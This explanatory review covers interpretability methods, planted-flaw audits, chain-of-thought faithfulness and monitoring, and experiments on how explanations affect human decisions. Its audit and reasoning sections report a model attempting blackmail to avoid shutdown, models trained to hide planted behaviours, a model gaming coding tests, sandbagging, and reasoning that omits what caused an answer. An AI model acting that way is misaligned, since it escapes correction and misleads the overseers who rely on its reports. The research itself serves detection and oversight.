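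To test whether an internal feature causes a behaviour, a researcher changes its strength from $f_j$ to $f_j'$ by adding $(f_j' - f_j)d_j$ to the activations, then lets the model continue. The rest of the activations stay the same, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

The reconstruction always leaves a remainder, and the penalty causes some of it. In the example, the loss is $(5 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the strength is 4.5, so the reconstruction falls 0.5 short even though the direction is correct. Lowering $\lambda$ shrinks the remainder but lets more directions become active, which makes each activation harder to read.

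The directions a dictionary learns also depend on its size, on $\lambda$ and on the text that supplied the activations. A small dictionary might have one direction for legal language, and a large one might have separate directions for contracts and court judgments. Both can be good solutions, because the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not how the network uses a direction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a dictionary of a million features and warn that a single feature may mix representations that ought to be separate. So a person who finds a direction for contracts has found a useful way to divide up the activations, but still needs an intervention to learn whether the model makes the same division.

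### Labels written by another model

People need descriptions of a model's internal features to make use of them, but a model can have a million features, too many to describe by hand. Researchers therefore show a language model the passages on which a feature is strongest and ask for a short description. They can then test the description by giving it alone to another model, which predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new passages. A description is better when these predictions are closer to the feature's actual responses.

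One of Gurnee and colleagues' features is labelled "numeric constraints and ranges" and responds to phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane". The label "mathematics" would also fit these examples, but it is far too broad. A test can reveal this only if it includes passages that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature responds to 100 passages, all about mortgage refusals, in a collection of 10,000. Its label is "finance", which fits those 100 passages and 900 others. The label would get a perfect score on a test that used only the 100 passages that activate the feature. Across the whole collection, it would wrongly predict a response to the other 900.

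Even a precise label describes only when a feature responds. A feature that responds to requests for medical advice might cause a refusal, cause a disclaimer or have no effect. To find out, a researcher has to raise or lower the feature's activation and see how the model's output changes.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing starts from one prompt, the internal features active on it at each layer, and the output that needs explaining. It produces a graph whose links show how much each feature contributed to later ones. A simple measure of the link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

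$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \, \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial f_s}$$

which is the source's strength multiplied by how fast the target rises with it. This applies the gradient methods of input attribution between internal features. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the graph might run from a feature for webs to one for spiders to the answer 8. People then remove weak links, group similar features and write the account in words, so their judgement shapes the final explanation.

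People can test the graph's predictions. Suppressing the spider feature should make the answer 8 less likely, and replacing it with an ant feature should produce 6. These tests are necessary because the links are approximations. Researchers often compute them while holding the model's attention fixed. Attention selects which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the graph does not show the reasons for that selection. The remainder from the dictionaries appears in the graph as unlabelled nodes, so the account has a gap wherever an important path runs through one of them.

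### The global workspace result

Gurnee and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, carried out the spider test with a tool that needs no dictionary. Their Jacobian lens starts from the model's own vocabulary. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes the average effect, over a thousand passages, of a small change in layer $\ell$'s activations at token $t$ on the last layer's activations at that token and every later token $t'$. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into token scores, gives a ranked list of the words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Each token in the vocabulary has a corresponding direction, and Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space"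 for the activations that can be formed by combining a few of these directions.

They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. On the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in the list at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activations' components along "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step prompts, these swaps put the matching new answer first 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The "spider" direction might have worked only because it contained some of the "8" direction. To rule this out, they also swapped the answers directly, and found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers.

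A further experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For 90 two-step prompts, the team built a probe for the unspoken concept and split its direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space. This is a problem for judging sparse autoencoders by how much of the activations they reconstruct, because the part they miss may be small and still decide the answer.

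The study also shows that a concept can be readable in the lens without the model using it for a given task. The team gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, without stating the language, and set it different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model identified the language as French, and when asked about a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens during that task would have been wrong to conclude that this direction kept the text in Spanish.

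Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every token also affected some tasks much more than others. The model did almost as well as before on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero when the team removed the directions in enough layers. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared store from which many specialised processes in the brain can read. In their account, flexible reasoning uses the J-space and automatic processing does not. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not depending on the J-space. The claim about automatic processing would then be true by definition, so the informative finding is which tasks turned out to need the J-space.

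After a successful exchange, we can say that the model used "spider" on the way to 8. The word's presence in the list is not enough to support that claim, as the Spanish passages show. The model may also have computed a concept that is missing from the list. The lens has only single tokens to work with, so "blackmail" appears as "black". In another set of exchanges, 42 of 48 involving countries succeeded and none of the 48 involving number words did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens has the wrong directions for them, and the experiment does not show which. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience, and *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, concludes that the result neither demonstrates it in Claude nor rules it out.

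### Looking for planted flaws

One of the team's experiments bears on whether people can learn something from internal explanations that they cannot learn from behaviour. The team placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted this in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The team then removed lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Mentions of a test fell to 3% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The original runs gave no sign of this tendency. However, people do not use the altered model, and even it rarely attempted blackmail.

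To compare methods fairly, researchers plant a flaw in a model and count how often investigators find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by fine-tuning the model either on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described the model as having it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method that also penalised confessions.

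The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working on its own. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without access to the target's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as fragments of plain text for the target to continue.

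The five tools that used activations included sparse autoencoders and steering, which adds a direction to the activations. Their average effect depended on how the target had come by its flaw:

| How the behaviour got in | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
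| Documents | Penalty for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | Penalty for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

The plain-text method with a helper model reached 86.6% even in the first row, where internal tools did best. Sparse autoencoders helped in one case there, a model with a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose features for AI governance and regulation prompted it to ask about policy. But it found the scepticism in 15 runs using a tool that forced the model to begin its answers with chosen words, again with a helper model.

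Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why good evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was relevant but too broad, and the investigator responded with generic questions about coding. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these plausible but false leads.

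These results are evidence against internal tools as this investigator used them, but weaker evidence about the information in the activations. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same readouts. Experiments with human teams in 2025 are also inconclusive. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model, but four teams are too few to measure how much internal access helped. In another experiment, access to behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Investigators therefore needed something more, but the experiment does not show that internal explanations provide it.

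On the model with the hidden objective, the Jacobian lens ranked "reward" and "bias" near the top of its list even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". It never did so on a comparison model without the objective. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective and counted those two words. An investigator who did not know it would have had to pick them out from among many ordinary words.

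### The lack of ground truth

Planting a flaw in a model is meant to provide a known answer, which ordinary models lack, but that answer can be wrong. *AuditBench* reports that all its Llama models showed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original model did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to 13 AuditBench models, with an untrained Qwen3-14B for comparison. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and did so at a rate at least 20 percentage points above the untrained model's. Only seven passed. If a model barely has its planted flaw, an investigator who doesn't report that flaw may be right.

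Conversely, an investigator may find a real quirk that the original model already had and get no credit for it. Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a flaw that arose during ordinary training could be spread more widely.

Researchers often have no planted answer for checking explanations of a model's intermediate steps, so they fall back on another explanation method. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator the Jacobian lens and had it assess 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 had represented internally in six conversations. The reference answers came from earlier work with natural-language autoencoders. In these, one model describes an activation vector in text and a second reconstructs the vector from that description, which can include invented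 details.

In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the model replied in Russian. According to the reference answer, the model had represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related words that early, so the investigator rejected the claim, and the judge marked it down for this. The investigator may have missed something real or correctly rejected a made-up claim. Nobody has an independent record of the model's internal state to check against.

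## The model's own written reasoning as an explanation

A language model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This seems like the easiest explanation to use, because it needs no access to the model's activations, covers the whole answer and is in ordinary language. Reasoning models write long chains of thought by default because their developers train them with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. If the bank had such a model assess a loan application, the loan officer could read several paragraphs about the applicant's income and debts, followed by the model's decision.

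On hard enough tasks, the chain of thought also serves as the model's working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. A result in the top layer can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it down, because each written token becomes part of the input for the next. If every layer could do one step of a calculation, a model with 60 layers would need the text for any calculation with more than 60 steps in a row.

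A model's written reasoning is not necessarily a true account of why it answered as it did. Training often rewards only the final answer, so the text has to help produce that answer but doesn't have to inform a reader. On an easy task, the model may not need the text as working memory, and the text may justify an answer the model had already reached.

### Reasoning the answer depends on

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing sentences. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

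Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when a model settles on its answer. They stopped two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, at many points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations so far, made the model answer immediately, and showed a second language model only the text so far, allowing it to decline to guess. If the probe and the forced answer match the final answer long before the second model can predict it from the text, the reasoning model is writing as though it were still undecided.

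This happened mostly on MMLU, which consists of exam questions that mainly require recall. The probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader of the text caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

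The forced answers show that the model can already give the answer the probe detects. Some of the later text may still be useful as a check. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, so they do not seem to be just for show. It was less clear whether a particular passage coincided with a shift.

People have trouble seeing which sentences in a model's reasoning affect later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from models' reasoning about simple maths problems and had the models rewrite a later sentence. They then showed 80 people four earlier sentences and asked which one's removal had changed the later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

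This result is less damaging than it sounds. In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model began with a different sentence. Someone who chose the sentence stating the sprint's length would have been wrong about what the model wrote next, but may have correctly identified the information needed for the calculation.

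### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness checks whether the written reasoning omits a known cause of the model's answer. It goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to Young, they gave models prompts with features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert or worked examples whose right answers followed a pattern in their positions. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

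Young's version of the test has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that changed to the hinted option}}$$

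Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models used six kinds of hint and measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so a lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters in use explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint and the method of identifying acknowledgements mattered much more. Young mainly used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether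 the reasoning relied on the hint. The alternative method first searched for telltale phrases, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of language models.

| What the hint claimed | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
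| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of judge also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models, with 68.3%, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, but first, with 98.9%, under the phrase search and panel. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model account for the difference. A model's faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the judge's instructions.

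Chance can also affect the result. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and different explanations when run twice on the same prompt. A model that switched at random to one of the other three options would pick the hinted one a third of the time, and the test would count this as the hint's influence. Young reduced the problem by turning off random sampling, but ran each question only once with each hint.

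Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Young describes a similar gap as systematic suppression, which goes further than the evidence because a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

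### What an unmentioned hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. Any short text has to leave out most of what a network computes. They ran the test on three small language models and found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings the answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains, and in one setting for 60%.

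They also asked what would happen if the model wrote its reasoning several times. If $c$ of $n$ samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen samples mentions it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this rose to almost 0.9 with 16 samples when the hint came from a professor. For the other two it stayed below 0.5, and for hints in metadata or visual marks it hardly rose at all. But faithful@16 is already about 0.9 when only 16 of 128 samples mention the hint. At that rate, the loan officer, who reads one explanation, would see the hint mentioned only one time in eight.

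Zaman and Srivastava's most interesting result is that a hint can influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. Suppose a loan file contains a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. The note leads the model to describe the applicant's debts more harshly, and that description leads it to refuse the loan. The reasoning helped to produce the decision, so it passes the test with the three dots. But it omits the manager's opinion, so the applicant would still get the wrong idea of why the bank refused the loan. Zaman and Srivastava are right that reasoning can matter to the answer even when it leaves out the hint, but the omission is still a serious fault for someone who wants to know the deciding reason.

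*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats a low rate of mentioning the hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, but considers a high rate only weak evidence of faithfulness. The text might mention the hint and still omit other causes or include steps that had no effect. The paper proposes matching each reasoning step with the activations behind it and testing whether those activations influence the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one test of faithfulness may not improve its results on others.

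Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for clearly illogical steps that a model presents as sound. People confirmed such steps in 2 of 172 questions for DeepSeek-R1 and in 13 of 69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. In separate chats, both models classified a step in each of those questions as clearly illogical, so an inability to recognise the errors does not explain why they presented the steps as sound.

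### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge the explanations that models write about their own answers much as Bilodeau and colleagues judged attributions, by whether they help to predict the model. They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees and others, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the answer for a similar profile, usually a real one that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

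$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% achieves 30% of the possible 20-point improvement. The actual results ranged from 11% to 37%, and chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outside observer lacks.

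Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which the average does not show. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave the principle of not intervening as its reason. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the four men.

Such failures did not generally involve protected characteristics. In predictions of income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common as usual when the person's education changed, but no more common than usual when sex, race or age changed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from the models' difficulty in expressing how they used the important features, rather than from hidden social bias. All the predictors were language models, so the study does not show whether the explanations would also help people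 predict better or would only persuade them.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what caused the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the model's behaviour. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a text can be useful to a monitor without explaining how the model reached its answer. Suppose the bank's model reaches a refusal immediately and then writes that it has not looked at the applicant's payslips. The remark did not affect the refusal, but the loan officer can learn from it that the model skipped a check.

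In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to grade written reasoning on two conditions for monitorability: legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They graded only the reasoning on hard problems that the models had solved, because the text on easy problems might be a later rationalisation. Five reasoning models scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. These figures describe ordinary use, and Emmons and colleagues regard them as a supplement to adversarial tests. High coverage means that a person could reach the answer from the text, but the model may have reached it another way.

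*Learning to Be Monitored* describes three other kinds of test, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2025. Depending on the test, the monitor looks for evidence that a change to the input influenced the model, evidence of a valid route to a correct answer, or a property of the model's behaviour that researchers have labelled independently.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a formula for tests that change the input. $X$ is 1 if the prompt contains a tip with the right answer, $Y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly, and $Z$ is 1 if the monitor finds that the reasoning relied on the tip:

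$$R = \frac{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0)}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)}, \qquad \text{score} = \min\left(\frac{P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}1)}{R},\; 1\right)$$

If the tip raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 80%, at least half of the correct answers depend on it, so $R$ is 0.5. A monitor that flags 30% of the correct answers scores 0.6. A monitor that flags every answer scores 1, because the formula does not count false alarms. A high score is informative only if a separate check shows that the monitor does not flag answers in which the tip played no part.

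*MonitorBench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of measurement to 1,514 cases in 19 tasks. Monitorability was higher when the model had to reason through the deciding factor to produce its answer, and it was lower in more capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Models that pass activations through the same layers several times before writing each token may be less monitorable, because they have more room for unwritten reasoning. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found that extra passes lowered the monitorability score on some tasks in adversarial tests. But these models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models they could test were small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

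### How much oversight can rest on the text

Chains of thought may be useful even if they are not completely faithful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks involving memory or planning. On this view, the hint test is weak evidence about hard tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues add that models have often stated in their reasoning that they were about to exploit a flaw or follow an instruction planted on a website.

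The case against relying on a model's written reasoning is that the conditions that make it useful may not last. Korbak and colleagues, who support monitoring, warn that more reinforcement learning could make the text less readable as English and that new model designs could do more reasoning in the activations. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good could also make the reasoning less faithful, which is a reason to keep it out of the reward. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, also calls this access to a model's reasoning fragile and asks for standards to measure it. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* presents nine tasks on which, even now, people and language models that read the reasoning often did no better than chance, though the tasks were chosen to be difficult in this way.

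Both positions can be right, because the first depends on the task and the second on how models develop. The argument from working memory is strong only for tasks that need more steps than a model can do without writing, and that limit rises as models improve. Korbak and colleagues say it is not yet known whether models can already do the most dangerous tasks without writing. An incriminating sentence is a good reason to investigate a model, but they caution that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without written reasoning.

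## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model, but researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether a loan officer makes better decisions after reading the explanation.

### What the experiments measure

An explanation might help someone predict what the model will do, make better decisions, rely on the model only when it is right, or learn the task. Each benefit needs its own test.

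A simulation test measures whether people can predict the model's answers. Participants might study 20 loan applications with the model's decisions, then predict its decisions on 20 new applications. Only some participants see explanations of the first 20 decisions. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model, even where the model is wrong. If participants also see explanations of the new cases, these can reveal the model's decisions. Anyone who reads "income: −0.4, debts: −0.6" can guess that the model refused the loan. Mayne and colleagues ran a simulation test with language models in place of people.

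A decision test compares people's final decisions with the truth, such as whether a loan applicant repaid. A reliance test uses the same decisions but separates the cases where the AI's advice was right from those where it was wrong. To test learning, researchers can take the AI away and check whether people do better on new cases than they did before.

People can gain in one of these respects without gaining in another. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Martens and colleagues turned SHAP scores into short stories. The stories greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning but did not affect whether their decisions agreed with the model's.

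In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people several kinds of explanation for a model that identifies birds. Participants preferred interactive explanations, in which labels or markers appeared under the pointer, to static ones, but they did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher. The study did not measure whether they made better decisions.

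### Choosing the comparison

Suppose loan officers judge 65% of test applications correctly on their own, 75% when they see the model's answer, and 76% when they also see an explanation. Officers who see both do 11 points better than officers working alone, but ten of those points come from the answer. Only a comparison with officers who see just the answer shows how much the explanation adds. If the model gets 80% right by itself, the bank would make fewer mistakes by leaving the officers out.

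In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had each of 48 people without legal expertise decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The charts significantly reduced bias by sex and ethnicity compared with decisions made alone, but improved fairness only marginally compared with the plain recommendations, which were balanced by design. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so any benefit from the charts did not depend on their accurately describing a real model.

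### What explanations add to the AI's answer

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles (XAI stands for explainable AI). The experiments covered tasks in which people classify cases and each decision is either right or wrong. Because some tasks are harder than others, a meta-analysis like this one expresses every result as a standardised difference:

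$$g \approx \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy in the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy between people}}$$

The exact formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants.

| Explained AI advice compared with | Standardised gain | 95% confidence interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | about 4,589 |
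| AI advice without explanations | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 7,706 |

If we assume that accuracy varies between loan officers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision per hundred applications. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6 points. The gain over no support would be 5.2 points. The two averages come from partly different experiments, so their difference only approximates what the AI's answer contributes, but Haag is right that most of the improvement seems to come from the answer.

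Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering factors such as whether the researchers assigned participants at random and whether they excluded any afterwards. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. When only the high-risk studies were left out, the gain was 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

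Most of the experiments are consistent with roughly the same small gain, although an average this small could also hide large benefits in some settings and harm in others. About half of the variation between the 68 estimates was more than chance would produce, but removing five unusual estimates cut that share to 15% and left the average at 0.10. The data therefore offer only modest support for Haag's conclusion that the value of explanations depends on the task and on how they are presented.

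The kind of explanation made no clear difference either. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the gain for feature attributions was statistically significant, but the differences between the three were well within what chance could produce.

Haag's average covers only the accuracy of people who make decisions while looking at the explanation. He left out experiments in which participants predicted the model's answer or saw the explanation only after deciding. A refused applicant could also use an explanation to contest the bank's decision, but none of these experiments measured that use.

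### People and generative AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, review a much larger body of experiments, combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. All the experiments used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. People working with AI did better than people working alone, with a standardised effect size of 0.53. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. In 2024 the same team found a similar pattern for mostly older kinds of AI, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

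In the new review, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). This need not conflict with Haag's result, because it comes from a different comparison. Suppose one experiment uses a strong AI with explanations, and people improve from 60% to 75%. They would have reached 74% with the AI's answers alone, but nobody tested that. Another experiment uses a weaker AI without explanations, and people improve from 60% to 65%. The gain over people alone is ten points larger in the experiment with explanations, although the explanations added only one point.

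Something like this may well have happened, because Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains where the AI was better at the task than the people were. They analysed each feature of the experiments separately without correcting for the number of features, so they treat the results as descriptive. Explanations may still do more for users of generative AI than for the people in Haag's studies, since a user can sometimes check an argument or code directly. Testing this would require giving people the same AI output with and without the explanation.

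The review is also new in that AI agents did almost all of the work. They screened 15,495 records, assessed 2,403 papers in full and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on another company's model rechecked 30 more. That agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. But a sample of 30 papers could show no errors even if nearly one paper in ten had them, and different models may make the same mistakes.

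In the review, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when unsuccessful small experiments stay unpublished. The loss of 0.35 is based on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers, but it remains a loss, so the main conclusion still holds.

### Overreliance

Someone who works with an AI can do better than the AI only by rejecting enough of its wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. For a decision with two options,

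$$\text{accuracy} = a\,f_{\text{right}} + (1-a)(1-f_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $f_{\text{right}}$ is the share of its right answers that the person follows, and $f_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of its wrong answers that the person follows. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, so a high $f_{\text{wrong}}$ is a sign of it.

Suppose the bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications. An officer follows 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so she decides 72 + 8 = 80 applications correctly. Explanations then make the model more convincing, and the officer follows 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. She still decides 76 + 4 = 80 applications correctly, but she now catches four of the model's errors instead of eight.

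Marusich and colleagues found much the same pattern with explanations written by the language model GPT-4o. Their 320 participants judged whether people in a census earned more than a certain income, or whether students would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and all but one group also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o was right in about two thirds of the student cases and about three quarters of the census cases.

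None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only its prediction, and somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect. The increase came largely from cases where the AI was wrong, though this finding was exploratory. Of the participants who saw only predictions, 30% did better than the AI, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those who saw the two persuasive kinds of explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

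The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance, but reliance seemed to drop with the extreme ones, which used exaggerated and manipulative language. A calm, ordinary paragraph made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate, so the risk is not limited to text written to persuade.

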